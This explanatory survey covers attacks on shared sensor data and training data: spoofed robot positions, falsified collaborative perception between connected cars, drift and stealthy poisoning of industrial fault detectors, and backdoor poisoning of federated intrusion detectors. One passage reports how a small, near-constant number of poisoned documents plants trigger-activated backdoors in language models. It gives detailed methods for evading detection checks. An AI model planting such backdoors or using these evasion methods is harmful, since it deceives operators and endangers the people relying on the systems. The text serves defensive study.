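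A robot's behavior can provide evidence that is missing from its signal. Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, study a planner that assigns jobs to robots based on their reported locations. Compromised robots report false locations to influence who gets which job, and they keep these close to their true locations because they know they are being monitored. The monitor uses data from real GPS spoofing to estimate how trustworthy each reported location is, and combines this estimate with evidence of how the robot carries out its tasks. The planner then stops using the robots that the monitor identifies as compromised.

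A robot that claims to be 100 metres from a passenger but is really 900 metres away will arrive late, even if its signal looks genuine. An honest robot stuck in traffic will also be late, so a single delay is weak evidence of a false report. In experiments with real spoofing data and taxi demand from San Francisco, Francos and colleagues found that removing robots that misreported their positions made routing stable again.

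## Connected cars that share what they see

The robots in the previous section exchange single values, such as a speed or a position. Connected cars can exchange detailed data about their surroundings by radio. In this approach, called collaborative perception, each car combines data from nearby cars with its own to locate vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, including those its own sensors cannot detect because they are round a corner or behind a parked lorry. Each car is both a node and its own fusion centre, and it has about a tenth of a second for each round.

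The technology is still at an early stage. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) that engineers standardised a radio link for it in 2017 and that road trials followed in Germany, France, the United States and Japan. According to SoS-VO's summary of their study, *Protecting Connected, Self-Driving Vehicles From Hackers*, many countries are still testing such networks on a small scale. Research published in 2026 still relies on simulators, recordings from a few test cars and open research software, so it is better evidence of how the method can fail than of how any carmaker's system would perform.

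### What a certified car can falsify

Most of this research uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Cars can share lidar data in three forms. They can send the raw points, which preserve every detail but need a lot of bandwidth. They can send features, a grid of numbers that a neural network computes from the points. The receiving car's network then merges these features with its own. Or they can send a short list of the objects they have detected.

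Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls one participating car, which has a valid identity and can sign false data with its genuine key. To falsify features precisely, the attacker also needs the neural network's parameters, which the attacker can get from that car if all the cars use the same network.

The attacker has little time and cannot see the victim's current scan. Zhang and colleagues solved this by preparing the false data from the previous scan and adjusting it for movement. They tested the attack on 300 simulated scenes with fake objects and 300 with erased objects. Each scene had three to five connected cars and a target within 30 metres of the victim.

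| Shared data | What the attacker changes | Fake object appears | Real object disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw laser points | moves points onto an invented surface | 86% | 87% |
| Features | alters the numbers for one patch of road | 90% | 99% |
| Object lists | adds or leaves out an entry | 99% | 0.3% |

An attempt to add a fake object counted as a success if the victim detected anything that overlapped the chosen place, which is a lenient test. When cars share lists of objects, erasing one almost never works, because any honest car that sees the object still lists it. When they share raw points or features, the receiver merges them before it looks for objects, so false data can change how it interprets honest data.

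For more realistic tests, Zhang and colleagues recorded eight scenes with three lidar-equipped cars at Mcity, a mock town in Michigan, and ran the attacks on the recordings. In one scene, as the victim car turned right, false laser points made a nonexistent moving car appear in 76% of scans over five seconds, and the driving software, Baidu Apollo, stopped to let it pass. In another, the attack hid an approaching car for the first 45 scans as the victim pulled out of a parking place. Apollo reported a collision, although no real cars crashed.

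### The reports nobody else can check

A car can check other cars' reports about road it can see, but it gains most from reports about places it cannot see. Suppose a lorry hides a crossing from four cars, and a fifth car, the only one with a view of the crossing, reports a cyclist there. The other four cannot check whether the report is true. A control centre has the same problem with the only meter on a line that is not part of any loop.

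Saving bandwidth can make these attacks worse. In *GLST*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study Where2comm, a system in which cars send only the most informative parts of their features and the receiver can request the areas it needs. An attacker can concentrate false data in those areas, and the receiver has fewer overlapping observations to compare.

Areas hidden from all the honest cars are usually some distance from the victim. In the simulated scenes of Zhang and colleagues, the honest cars together covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, give a typical example of a blind-spot attack in which the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. They conclude that such attacks rarely matter for safety, but that may be too reassuring, since a car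 at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds. Coverage also depends on how many honest cars take part. If the victim and the attacker are the only connected cars at a junction, no other car can check the attacker's data about areas the victim cannot see. Cars may therefore be most vulnerable in the first years of deployment, when few cars are connected.

### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

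Zhang and colleagues' defence makes each car share a second, simpler description of its surroundings. This occupancy map, about 10 kilobytes in size, marks each area of road as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver then makes two comparisons:

1. It compares the maps with each other. If one car marks an area as free and another marks it as occupied, at least one of them is wrong.
2. It merges the maps and compares the result with the objects it has detected. An object in free space may be fake, and an occupied area without a detected object may mean that someone has erased one.

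The receiver trusts its own map over the others. It ignores small conflicts because the cars' clocks and positions never match perfectly. An attacker can also send a false map, but it will conflict with the map of any honest car that sees the same place. The attacker could instead create conflicts everywhere to make the shared maps useless. The receiver would then have only its own map, and the share of fake or mistaken objects it catches would fall from 80–85% to 70–78%.

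The method's headline detection rate is 91.5% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Detection rates for individual types of attack are lower, between 81% and 84%, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 5.6%. The false-alarm rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for cars, because small errors in a map matter more when the object is small. If 3% of scans raised a false alarm, a car making ten scans a second would have 18 false alarms a minute, far too many to brake for. However, most of the false alarms concerned objects at least 60 metres from any honest car, so a car could give alarms at that distance less weight.

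The check takes 92 milliseconds. In the Mcity scenes, it gave a warning at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. In that time, a car braking at 7 m/s² can slow from 50 km/h to about 12 km/h, which would make a crash much less severe but might not prevent it.

The defence needs at least one honest car with a view of the falsified area. It shows that two cars disagree, but not always which one is lying. A majority vote can settle this only if most nearby cars are honest.

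### Trying random groups of partners

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes another defence, which needs no extra maps. A car compares what it detects alone with what it detects when it includes data from a random group of partners. If the two results are similar enough, the car accepts the group. Otherwise it draws another group, and if it runs out of time, it relies on its own sensors.

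The number of draws depends on the share of attackers, η, and the size of the group, s. If the pool of partners is large, a group contains no attackers with probability (1 − η)^s. The chance of at least one clean group in N draws is therefore

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N.

If 20% of the partners are attackers and the car draws three partners at random, the group is clean, meaning it has no attackers, with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The probability that seven draws all include an attacker is 0.488⁷, or about 0.7%, so seven draws give a 99.3% chance of at least one clean group. Six draws would give 98.6%. If 40% of the partners are attackers, the car needs 19 draws to reach 99%.

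The formula overestimates the chance of finding a clean group, one without an attacker, when the pool is small. With five partners, one of them an attacker, only four of the ten possible groups of three are clean, so seven random draws include at least one clean group 97.2% of the time. If the car never draws the same group twice, seven draws always include a clean group, because only six groups contain the attacker.

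Li and colleagues tested this case in a simulator. They measured average precision, an object-detection score that is 100 when the system finds every object and makes no false detections.

| How the car detects objects | Average precision |
|---|---|
| All partners, no defence | 39.7 |
| Own sensors only | 63.5 |
| Up to 3 draws per scan | 74.8 |
| Up to 7 draws per scan | 77.3 |
| Three honest partners, chosen in advance | 78.0 |

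Without a defence, sharing was much worse than driving alone, but with seven draws the car recovered almost all the benefit of three honest partners. Each draw took 27 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, so seven roughly fit the simulator's rate of five scans a second. At ten scans a second there would be time for only three draws, which found a clean group in 77% of scans. A car that keeps the same partners for a while can remember which ones passed, but this helps less with oncoming cars, which meet only briefly.

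Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *All Vehicles Can Lie* that the car's own view may also be false, for example if someone shines a laser at its lidar. They compare each scan with the last one the car accepted. The objects detected in consecutive scans normally had a similarity of about 0.8, but under attack it rarely exceeded 0.3. The car splits all the vehicles, including itself, into two groups and tests each group. If the split is random and there are k attackers, the probability that a group contains no attackers is about 1/2ᵏ, so if a quarter of the tests pass, there are probably two attackers. The record of which vehicles were in failed groups then helps to identify the attackers.

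This method takes about 2.5 tests per scan, however many cars participate, and restored precision to 79–87% of its pre-attack level. It assumes the first scan is correct. Comparing each scan with the last accepted one also seems poorly suited to catching an attack that changes the picture slowly.

### Attacks designed to pass the checks

Sampling works well against attacks that fill the road with false objects, but one false object barely changes the comparison. If a car detects 20 objects alone and 21 with its partners, the two lists still share 20 of 21 objects. The car cannot require a closer match, because honest partners also add objects it cannot see. Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that subtle attacks might get past their defence, but knew of none.

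*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack, which exploits the occupancy maps that the defence relies on. The maps show every participant which areas no honest car can see. The attack predicts where those areas will be two scans ahead and puts a fake object there. The table shows how often each defence succeeded, and its last row comes from Zhang, Zhang and Mao.

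| Attack | Occupancy maps | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Many false objects at once | 100% | 100% |
| One fake object at a preset place | 83.5% | 12% |
| One fake object where honest cars cannot see | 32% | 15% |
| A visible car shifted slightly | 4.6% for shifts under 0.5 m | at most 5% |

A fake object becomes harder to hide the longer the attack lasts. When the attack continued for three more scans, the success rate of the occupancy maps rose from 32% to 63%. The maps also remained fairly effective, at 78%, against attacks that erase a real object, because the attacker cannot choose where that object is. Tao and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation.

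Zhang, Zhang and Mao's attack shifts the apparent position of a real car that the victim can see, by at most 0.5 metres per scan, so it does not need a blind spot. If the car is 4 metres long, a sideways shift of 0.5 metres puts 2 m² of it in free space. The occupancy check ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 m², so it raises no alarm. The researchers set the check to allow false alarms in 5% of normal cases, so its detection rate of 4.6% is no better than chance.

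The small shifts matter because a self-driving car predicts where others are going. Three shifts in a row towards the victim's lane can look like the start of a lane change. They typically added up to an error of about 1.4 metres in the tracked position, which the prediction software enlarged to between 3 and 5 metres. In a driving simulator, the victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs and on average lost half its speed within a second. When the attack shifted a stopped car out of the victim's lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs.

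Zhang, Zhang and Mao also propose a defence, which compares the cars' features only around objects that could affect the victim's driving. The attack changes less than 0.04% of the feature grid, too little to show up in a comparison of the whole grid. With false alarms again at 5%, the defence detected 58–84% of the multi-scan attacks in simulated data, but only about half in V2X-Real, a set of recordings from real vehicles. It relies mainly on the attacker amplifying the false features to outweigh the honest ones. In single-scan simulations without amplification, the attack succeeded less often, in 42–68% of cases, but the defence detected only 9–15%.

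Using different neural networks in different cars offers little protection. In one test, Zhang, Zhang and Mao developed the attack on one network, and it succeeded 87.5% of the time against another. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) also reports attacks that work across different networks without querying the victim's network. Some of the tests used recordings from real cars.

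Defences that score each partner over time can miss short attacks, because a few false scans barely change a long honest record. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tested two such defences on attacks lasting five scans, and they reached between 0.47 and 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sampling flagged about 1% of attackers and 1% of honest cars.

Additional attackers help only modestly when they all try to move the same object. In Zhang, Zhang and Mao's tests, the average overlap between the detected car and its false position rose from 0.53 with one attacker to 0.62 with two and 0.64 with three. Colluding cars do more damage to defences that judge partners by the similarity of their data, because several false reports can resemble one another and make an honest one look like the outlier. A defence by He and colleagues therefore compares features over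 the whole scene, patch by patch, and against the layout that the car sees for itself. With four attackers, it kept an average precision of 0.69 out of 1, while the precision of earlier defences fell much further. But the attackers in this simulation chose their false data independently, and a coordinated group could probably do better.

### Withdrawing a liar's certificate

When a check exposes a lying car, the victim can ignore it immediately, but the next car it meets will still trust it. Certificate revocation is meant to warn everyone. An authority issues the certificates that cars use to sign their messages, and it can withdraw them in four steps:

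1. A car whose check fails saves the signed messages and sends them to the authority in a misbehaviour report.
2. The authority collects reports and decides whether the accused car is lying, has a faulty sensor or is itself the victim of false reports.
3. It adds the car's certificates to a revocation list. To prevent tracking, cars may switch between many short-lived certificates, so the authority has to find all those that belong to the same car.
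4. Other cars download the list and reject messages signed with those certificates.

Each step of revocation takes time. Suppose cars upload their reports in the evening, the authority takes a day to review them, and cars download a new revocation list every night. The attacker can then continue for about two days, whereas three false scans take only 0.3 seconds. The authority can instead refuse to issue the attacker new certificates, but the attacker can keep sending until its existing ones run out. Revocation therefore limits repeat attacks but does not protect the first victim.

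It also depends on the checks that produce the reports. If the authority acts after three reports and cars detect 80% of attacks, it will act after about four attacks. If cars detect only 4.6%, it will act after about 65 attacks. If the checks also raise false alarms in 5% of normal cases, an honest car would collect three reports after about 60 checks, slightly sooner than an attacker who is detected 4.6% of the time. A higher threshold would not help, because honest cars would still reach it first. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker can send false data to one victim and genuine data to everyone else, so that only the victim can report the attack.

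### Using reports only as warnings

Operators could require device attestation from cars as well as phones, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider it too slow for real-time use, and every car would need special hardware.

A car could instead limit what other cars' reports can make it do. It could use them to slow down for something it cannot see, but never to dismiss an object that its own sensors detect or to drive faster past a hidden area. An attacker who erased an object from the shared reports would then leave the car no worse off than one without sharing, and misreporting the position of a car it can see would have no effect. A false report of a cyclist behind a lorry could still make the car brake unnecessarily, which is dangerous if another car is close behind.

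This rule loses some of the benefit of sharing, because a car could no longer rely on a message that the road round the corner is clear. It is also hard to apply to merged features, which do not keep each car's contribution separate. Zhang, Zhang and Mao note that nobody has a reliable way to decide when a car's own view is good enough. Still, the rule seems a better basis for early deployment than detection alone, since it limits the harm from a false message even if the car does not detect it.

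## Training a model on records from compromised sensors

Data poisoning can do damage months after the false records are inserted, whereas the false messages between cars had to take effect within seconds. Industrial plants are vulnerable when they train fault detectors on past readings from their own sensors. Once false records have shifted the alarm level, the detector doesn't flag genuine readings from a failing machine, and the attacker no longer needs access to the sensor.

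### An alarm set from past readings

Suppose a plant collects 1,000 vibration readings from a healthy pump, with a mean of 2.0 millimetres per second and a standard deviation of 0.2. The plant sets its alarm threshold three standard deviations above the mean, at 2.6, so a failing bearing that vibrates at 3.0 triggers the alarm.

An attacker now replaces 100 of the records with false readings of 3.0. The mean rises only to 2.1, but the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, rises from 0.04 to

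0.9 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (3.0 − 2.0)² = 0.126.

The standard deviation is now 0.355, so the alarm threshold is 2.1 + 3 × 0.355, or about 3.2, and the failing bearing no longer sets off the alarm.

The plant could use the median instead of the mean, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the standard deviation. The MAD is the median distance of the readings from their median. Multiplying it by 1.48 gives the standard deviation when the readings are normally distributed. With 10% false records, the alarm threshold then moves only to about 2.7, and the plant still detects the fault.

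| Share of records falsified at 3.0 | Alarm from mean and standard deviation | Alarm from median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 7% | 3.03 | 2.68 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 2.71 |
| 25% | 3.65 | 3.03 |

The median and the MAD both have a breakdown point of about one half, but the plant misses this fault when only a quarter of the records are false. To hide the fault, an attacker only has to move the alarm level by 0.4, which is much easier than moving it arbitrarily far.

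If the alarm threshold is set from the mean and standard deviation, the attacker can also use far fewer records by making them more extreme. Two readings of 10 among 1,000 raise the threshold to about 3.2, as much as a hundred readings of 3.0 would. A simple range check would probably catch the two readings of 10.

### Drifting past the filter

If the plant already has an alarm at 2.6, it can discard every reading above that level before it retrains the detector. This removes all the false readings of 3.0. But an attacker who controls the sensor can raise all its readings slowly, for example by 0.1 a month, as with the hall thermometer. If the plant retrains each month on the readings that passed the filter, the alarm level rises to about 2.7 after one month and 3.1 after five. The filter discards less than 1% of the readings in any month. The attacker can then stop, and a real fault at 3.0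 will not trigger the alarm.

The median does not help here because the attacker shifts all of this sensor's records, not just a minority. Alarms rise to about six times their normal number, which would hint at the attack, but a slower drift would trigger fewer. Comparing the readings with those from the month the pump was installed would reveal the whole shift.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested such drift on data from a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. Their detector was a neural network that predicts the plant's readings and raises an alarm if its predictions stay too far from the actual readings. It retrained only on data that had caused no alarm. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the detector and controlled one water-level sensor. The attacker aimed to report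 a false level that would make a tank overflow or run dry, without setting off the detector.

The simpler of two methods moved the false readings towards the final attack in the largest steps that raised no alarm. It succeeded for six of seven attacks regardless of how much data the detector examined at once, and needed between 1 and 39 false sequences. It succeeded for the seventh only when the detector examined the shortest stretches of data.

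Lower alarm thresholds, longer stretches of data, and running two different detectors side by side all made the attacks harder. On artificial signals, the attacker needed five or eight false sequences to fool one detector, but 62 to fool both. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier study of the same plant's data, found that a similar detector resisted all ten attacks tested. The risk seems to depend heavily on the detector's settings and the attacker's method. Kravchik and colleagues point out that the attacker often needed more false data than there was original training data. Such a long attack gives operators time to notice it, and natural changes in the plant can undo it.

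Official advice on telling drift from attack may make operators too trusting of gradual changes. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be attacks. That is probably true of most changes, but an attacker can also alter readings gradually. An operator who sees a gradual change should check the sensor before retraining a model on its readings.

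### False labels, false measurements and backdoors

The pump's alarm needs no labels because the plant assumes that its training records show normal operation. Other detectors learn from records that a technician has labeled "healthy" or "faulty", which gives an attacker more ways to interfere.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False label | the technician's mark | a reading of 3.0 from a failing pump, marked "healthy" |
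| False measurement, correct label | the reading | a false reading of 3.0 from a pump that a technician has inspected and correctly marked "healthy" |
| Backdoor | records containing a chosen pattern, and often their labels | readings from failing pumps, marked "healthy" whenever the motor current briefly dips in a particular way |

An attacker who can edit the maintenance database can falsify labels without touching a sensor. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who only changes labels may need to relabel a large share of the data to degrade the whole model. A handful of false labels can be enough to make the model misjudge a few chosen cases.

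"Clean-label" poisoning attacks leave the training labels unchanged. They suit an attacker who controls a sensor but has no control over the people who inspect the machines. If the attacker falsifies a pump's vibration readings, a second inspection of the pump would not reveal the attack, because the label is correct. The plant would have to measure the vibration again with another instrument.

A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary physical object or scene. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger for a camera-based object detector was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success rate levelled off once more than about 0.9% of the training images contained the trigger. The detector's performance on other images remained stable, so a plant that tested it only on ordinary images would not discover the backdoor.

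### False records that look ordinary

A robust fit works best when false records are unusual, so a careful attacker makes them look like ordinary records. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, January 2026) measures how much damage such records can do. It studies regression, in which a model predicts a number from other numbers, such as a pump's vibration from its speed and load.

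The attack chooses false records that maximise

α × (the model's error) − (1 − α) × (the risk of detection),

after scaling the two quantities so that neither dominates. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1 mostly about staying hidden. The risk term is lowest for records that lie about one typical error above or below the correct prediction, where many honest records lie too. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

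Carnerero-Cano and colleagues poisoned up to 45% of the records in four public data sets, which covered loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. They justify this high share by arguing that plants often buy their devices from a few suppliers, so an attacker who finds one weakness can compromise many sensors with little extra effort. The more conspicuous attacks did more damage when there was no defence, but the stealthy ones got past the defences.

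The tests included four defences that do not need trusted data. Huber regression gives large errors less weight. TRIM repeatedly refits the model to the records with the smallest errors. SEVER removes records that pull the fit unusually hard in one direction. Proda fits models to many small random groups of records and keeps the best model. TRIM, SEVER and Proda generally worked well when few records were false and worse when many were. Huber regression did poorly on three of the four data sets. When the attacker mainly wanted stealth, most of the defences left the model less accurate than no defence at all.

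A defence against false readings can increase the error they cause. For example, six honest readings of 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 have a mean of 1.95. An attacker adds four readings of 2.3, which raises the mean to 2.09. The plant's operators know that four of the ten readings are false, so they follow TRIM's method of keeping the six readings closest to the mean, recalculating the mean from those, and repeating. The mean moves to 2.13, then 2.20, and settles at 2.25, with all four false readings kept and four honest ones discarded. The median of the ten readings, 2.15, is also further from the honest mean than their plain average of 2.09.

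The study's own defence, BayesClean, fits a model that predicts a value and a standard deviation for each record. It then rejects records that lie too many standard deviations from their predicted values. Poisoned records that disagree with the rest increase the standard deviations and so widen the accepted range, which lets the defence adapt even when the number of false records is unknown. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when more than 20–30% of the records were poisoned, even if the attack was stealthy.

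In the experiments, however, BayesClean rejected or set aside every record more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. If that range applies equally on both sides and the errors follow a normal distribution, the plant would lose about 62% of its legitimate records even without an attack. The attacks were also not designed to evade BayesClean, so an attacker who knows about it could probably do more damage than the attacks in these tests did. It still seems worth trying where many sensors share a weakness. Neural networks were harder to protect than linear models with every defence tested.

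### When 250 documents are enough

These results all describe the threat as a share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that the share can be the wrong measure for language models. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Larger models received more text, as is usual in practice.

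The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained an ordinary passage, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's.

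The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained existing models further on a smaller set of examples, this time to make them comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

This undermines any rule that accepts data as long as the poisoned share stays below a fixed percentage. A 0.1% limit allows 100 poisoned documents in a collection of 100,000, but 10,000 in a collection of 10 million, which is 40 times as many as this attack needed. It also casts doubt on the NSA's advice to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. Further training on clean data after the poisoning did weaken one of the backdoors, but slowly.

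The number 250 is not a safe limit either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs meant to plant a backdoor in a small language model that operates software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), attacks that used the same number of poisoned examples succeeded between 3% and 80% of the time, depending on which examples the attacker chose. A defender who tests only random examples could therefore badly underestimate the danger. Souly and colleagues caution that they tested simple behaviours and did not check whether the backdoors would survive developers' usual safety training.

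### Why sensor models may differ

The share of false readings matters for the pump's alarm. One hundred false readings of 3.0 among 1,000 move the alarm threshold to about 3.2, but the same hundred among 100,000 move it only to 2.61. The threshold depends on two numbers, and every record influences both. A language model has billions of parameters and can probably learn a rare response to a rare phrase without changing much else.

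Theoretical results are mixed for models between these extremes. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that, in a simple model that minimises squared errors, the share of poisoned records affects how well the model learns both the trigger and its normal task. But *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single record can insert a backdoor into a linear classifier if the attacker can make it strong enough. Limiting the values a sensor may report could make this harder. Plant operators therefore cannot assume that their models are safer than language models just because they are simpler.

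Counting poisoned records is less useful for sensors than for documents. A sensor that reports once a second produces 250 readings in just over four minutes, so an attacker who controls it can supply thousands. Gaining control of more sensors is harder. Plant operators should therefore ask how many compromised sensors their model can tolerate.

### Bounds that count sensors

Certified defences can provide a proof of how well a model resists false records. Vassilev and colleagues describe one type that splits the training data into separate groups, trains a model on each group and combines their predictions by vote. A false record can affect only the model trained on its group.

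Suppose 25 models, each trained on a separate group of records, judge whether a pump is healthy, and they vote 20 to 5 for "faulty". An attacker would have to change eight votes to reverse the result, making it 12 to 13, so corrupting up to seven groups cannot change the judgement. This holds for any kind of poisoning, including backdoors, because it doesn't depend on how a corrupted model behaves.

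The guarantee depends on how the plant groups the records. If it distributes them at random, one compromised sensor contributes false records to all 25 groups and the guarantee is useless. If it puts all the records from each sensor in the same group, the guarantee covers any seven sensors. This requires many similar pumps, and each model learns from only a twenty-fifth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. The bound also guarantees only that the false records will not change the outcome of the vote, which can be wrong even without them.

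### Discarding outliers without losing real faults

Filtering is much cheaper, and the NSA's guidance recommends removing anomalous records before every training run. But this can also remove records of real faults, because they are anomalies too. Suppose a plant has 100,000 vibration records, 20 of them from a failing bearing. A filter that removes everything more than three standard deviations above the mean would discard those 20 and about 135 healthy readings.

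Losing those 20 records is a serious problem for a model that has to recognise a bearing fault, since they may be the plant's only examples, but it does not affect the pump's alarm, which should model a healthy pump. The plant can set the 155 records aside instead of deleting them, and ask staff to compare them with the repair log. Records from a fault that a mechanic confirmed can go back into the training data.

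Automatic filters also become less reliable when some kinds of record are rare. *RPP* (2026) compares several filters on data with different degrees of imbalance. On balanced data, a filter called SCALE-UP found all the poisoned samples from one simple backdoor attack and wrongly flagged 19% of the clean samples. On highly imbalanced data, it found 67% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 54% of the clean ones. Plant records are usually very imbalanced because machines work normally most of the time.

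An outlier filter that removes records with large errors may miss backdoor records. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) explains that neural networks generally learn backdoor records more easily than honest ones, so the poisoned records tend to have unusually small errors. No fixed limit separates the two groups cleanly, because some honest records are also easy to learn. The paper's method is to deliberately train a strongly backdoored model, use it to identify the poisoned records, and train a new model on the rest. In a plant, the easiest honest records to learn are probably routine ones, so discarding some of them would do little harm.

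### A small set of trusted readings

A plant can also check its training data against readings the attacker could not have altered. A technician might inspect the pump and take 50 readings with a calibrated portable instrument. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the mean of those readings has a typical error of 0.2/√50, or about 0.03. A training mean of 2.1 would be clearly different from a trusted mean near 2.0. Repeating this every month would expose the slow drift early and show whether the pump itself had changed.

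Tests against the stealthy regression attacks provide some evidence for this approach. A defence called DUTI, which looks for the training records that most increase the error on a small trusted set, did well on three of the four data sets tested by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, but poorly on the Boston house prices. The trusted set was about 3% the size of the training data each time, but for Boston that was only eight records, which may explain the failure.

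The trusted readings have to cover the conditions where the plant will use the model. If all 50 come from a pump at half speed, they cannot reveal false records that affect only full speed. Trusted readings also cannot reveal a backdoor unless they happen to contain its trigger. Still, for many plants, spending an afternoon taking them with a portable instrument probably gives the most protection for the effort among these defences, because it supplies some of the ground truth that the others lack.

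### Provenance and rollback

Provenance, a record of where data came from and who has handled it, helps mainly after someone has discovered an attack. NSA's guidance recommends a signed ledger that lets users add entries but not change old ones. Anyone who revises a record should sign the revision. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the data. This advice is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review it.

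These measures work well when the original data was correct. Some image collections, for example, are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired addresses and replace the pictures. According to the guidance, this can cost as little as $60. A hash, a short code computed from the original picture, reveals the replacement. If a vibration sensor is compromised, however, there is no correct original to compare with, so the ledger preserves the false reading.

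But the ledger also shows which sensor produced each record. If the plant finds in August that someone tampered with a sensor in March, it can remove that sensor's records from March onwards and retrain the model. Vassilev and colleagues also describe "poison forensics", which works backwards from a model's mistake to the training records that caused it. This can help when nobody knows which sensor to suspect.

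To roll back, the plant has to keep the original readings as well as old versions of the model. A sensor that reports once a second needs about half a gigabyte a year if each reading and its timestamp take up 16 bytes, so storage is rarely an obstacle. Deciding how far back to go is harder. In the drift example, restoring the previous month's model after five months would lower the alarm only from 3.1 to 3.0. The plant would need the model from before the drift began, which it no longer has if it overwrites the old model at every retraining.

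## An intrusion detector trained jointly by many home networks

The plant in the previous section could train a fault detector on its own records, but a single household has too few. A smart plug or a weather station sends so little traffic that a detector trained in one home would take a long time to learn what is normal. Federated learning addresses this by training one model from updates computed in many homes. The traffic, which could reveal when people are out or asleep, stays in each home, but this means the operator cannot inspect the data behind an update.

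### How the homes train one model

*DÏoT* (2018) describes an intrusion detector of this kind, a system that watches network traffic for signs that someone has hacked a device. Each home has a security gateway, a router that sees the traffic of all the home's devices. For each type of device, the gateways and a central server train a neural network to recognise normal sequences of packets, the small units in which devices send data. They repeat four steps:

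1. The server sends the current model to every gateway.
2. Each gateway trains the model a little further on recent traffic from its own device of that type.
3. It sends the result back. The difference from the model it received is its update.
4. The server averages the results and sends out the new model.

The server is the fusion centre here. If gateway i has nᵢ training records and its model has the parameters Wᵢ, the new model is

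G = Σ nᵢWᵢ / Σ nᵢ,

so gateways with more data count for more. The gateways then use the model to raise an alarm when a device's traffic departs from the normal pattern, and they leave that traffic out of later training.

The design assumes that no device is hacked at first, so the first model learns only legitimate traffic. *DÏoT* identifies later retraining as the weak point, because an undetected hacked device can then feed the model false examples.

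### Infected devices and honest gateways

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) showed how such an attack could work. The attacker takes over cheap household devices but not the gateways. An infected device mixes a little malicious traffic into its normal traffic. The gateway, which is working correctly, trains on the mixture as normal behaviour and sends the resulting update to the server. After a few rounds, the shared model has a backdoor triggered by the malware's own traffic, which it accepts as normal in every home, including homes with no infected device.

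The experiments used traffic recorded from 46 household devices and attack traffic from five devices infected with Mirai, malware that hijacks such devices to flood websites with requests. On average, the infected devices could add about 37 malicious packets for every 100 normal ones before the existing detector flagged the traffic.

In a test with 100 simulated gateways and one type of weather station, Nguyen and colleagues added 35 malicious packets per 100 normal ones in 20 of the homes. The joint model then accepted all the malicious traffic and still recognised all the normal traffic, so its accuracy on normal traffic did not reveal the attack. The attack was less than fully successful only when 5% or fewer of the gateways had an infected device.

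They also tried two defences. In one, the server sorted the models into two groups by their distances from each other and discarded the smaller group. With infected devices in 25 of 100 homes, this removed the poisoned models when the devices added 30 malicious packets per 100 normal ones. At 20 per 100 it did not remove them, and after three rounds the joint model accepted all the malicious traffic.

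In the other defence, the server shrank unusually large updates and added random noise to the average. Even at the highest noise level tested, the attack succeeded completely after four rounds with 20 malicious packets per 100. The noise also made the detector wrongly flag 5.8% of normal traffic, enough that a household would probably switch it off.

Nguyen and colleagues divided the recordings for each type of device among the gateways, so the simulated homes were more alike than real ones. That should have made poisoned models easier to pick out, so the first defence's failure is more worrying. But one home in five is a large share for an attacker to infect, and later research has argued mainly about this point.

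### Gateways that send false updates

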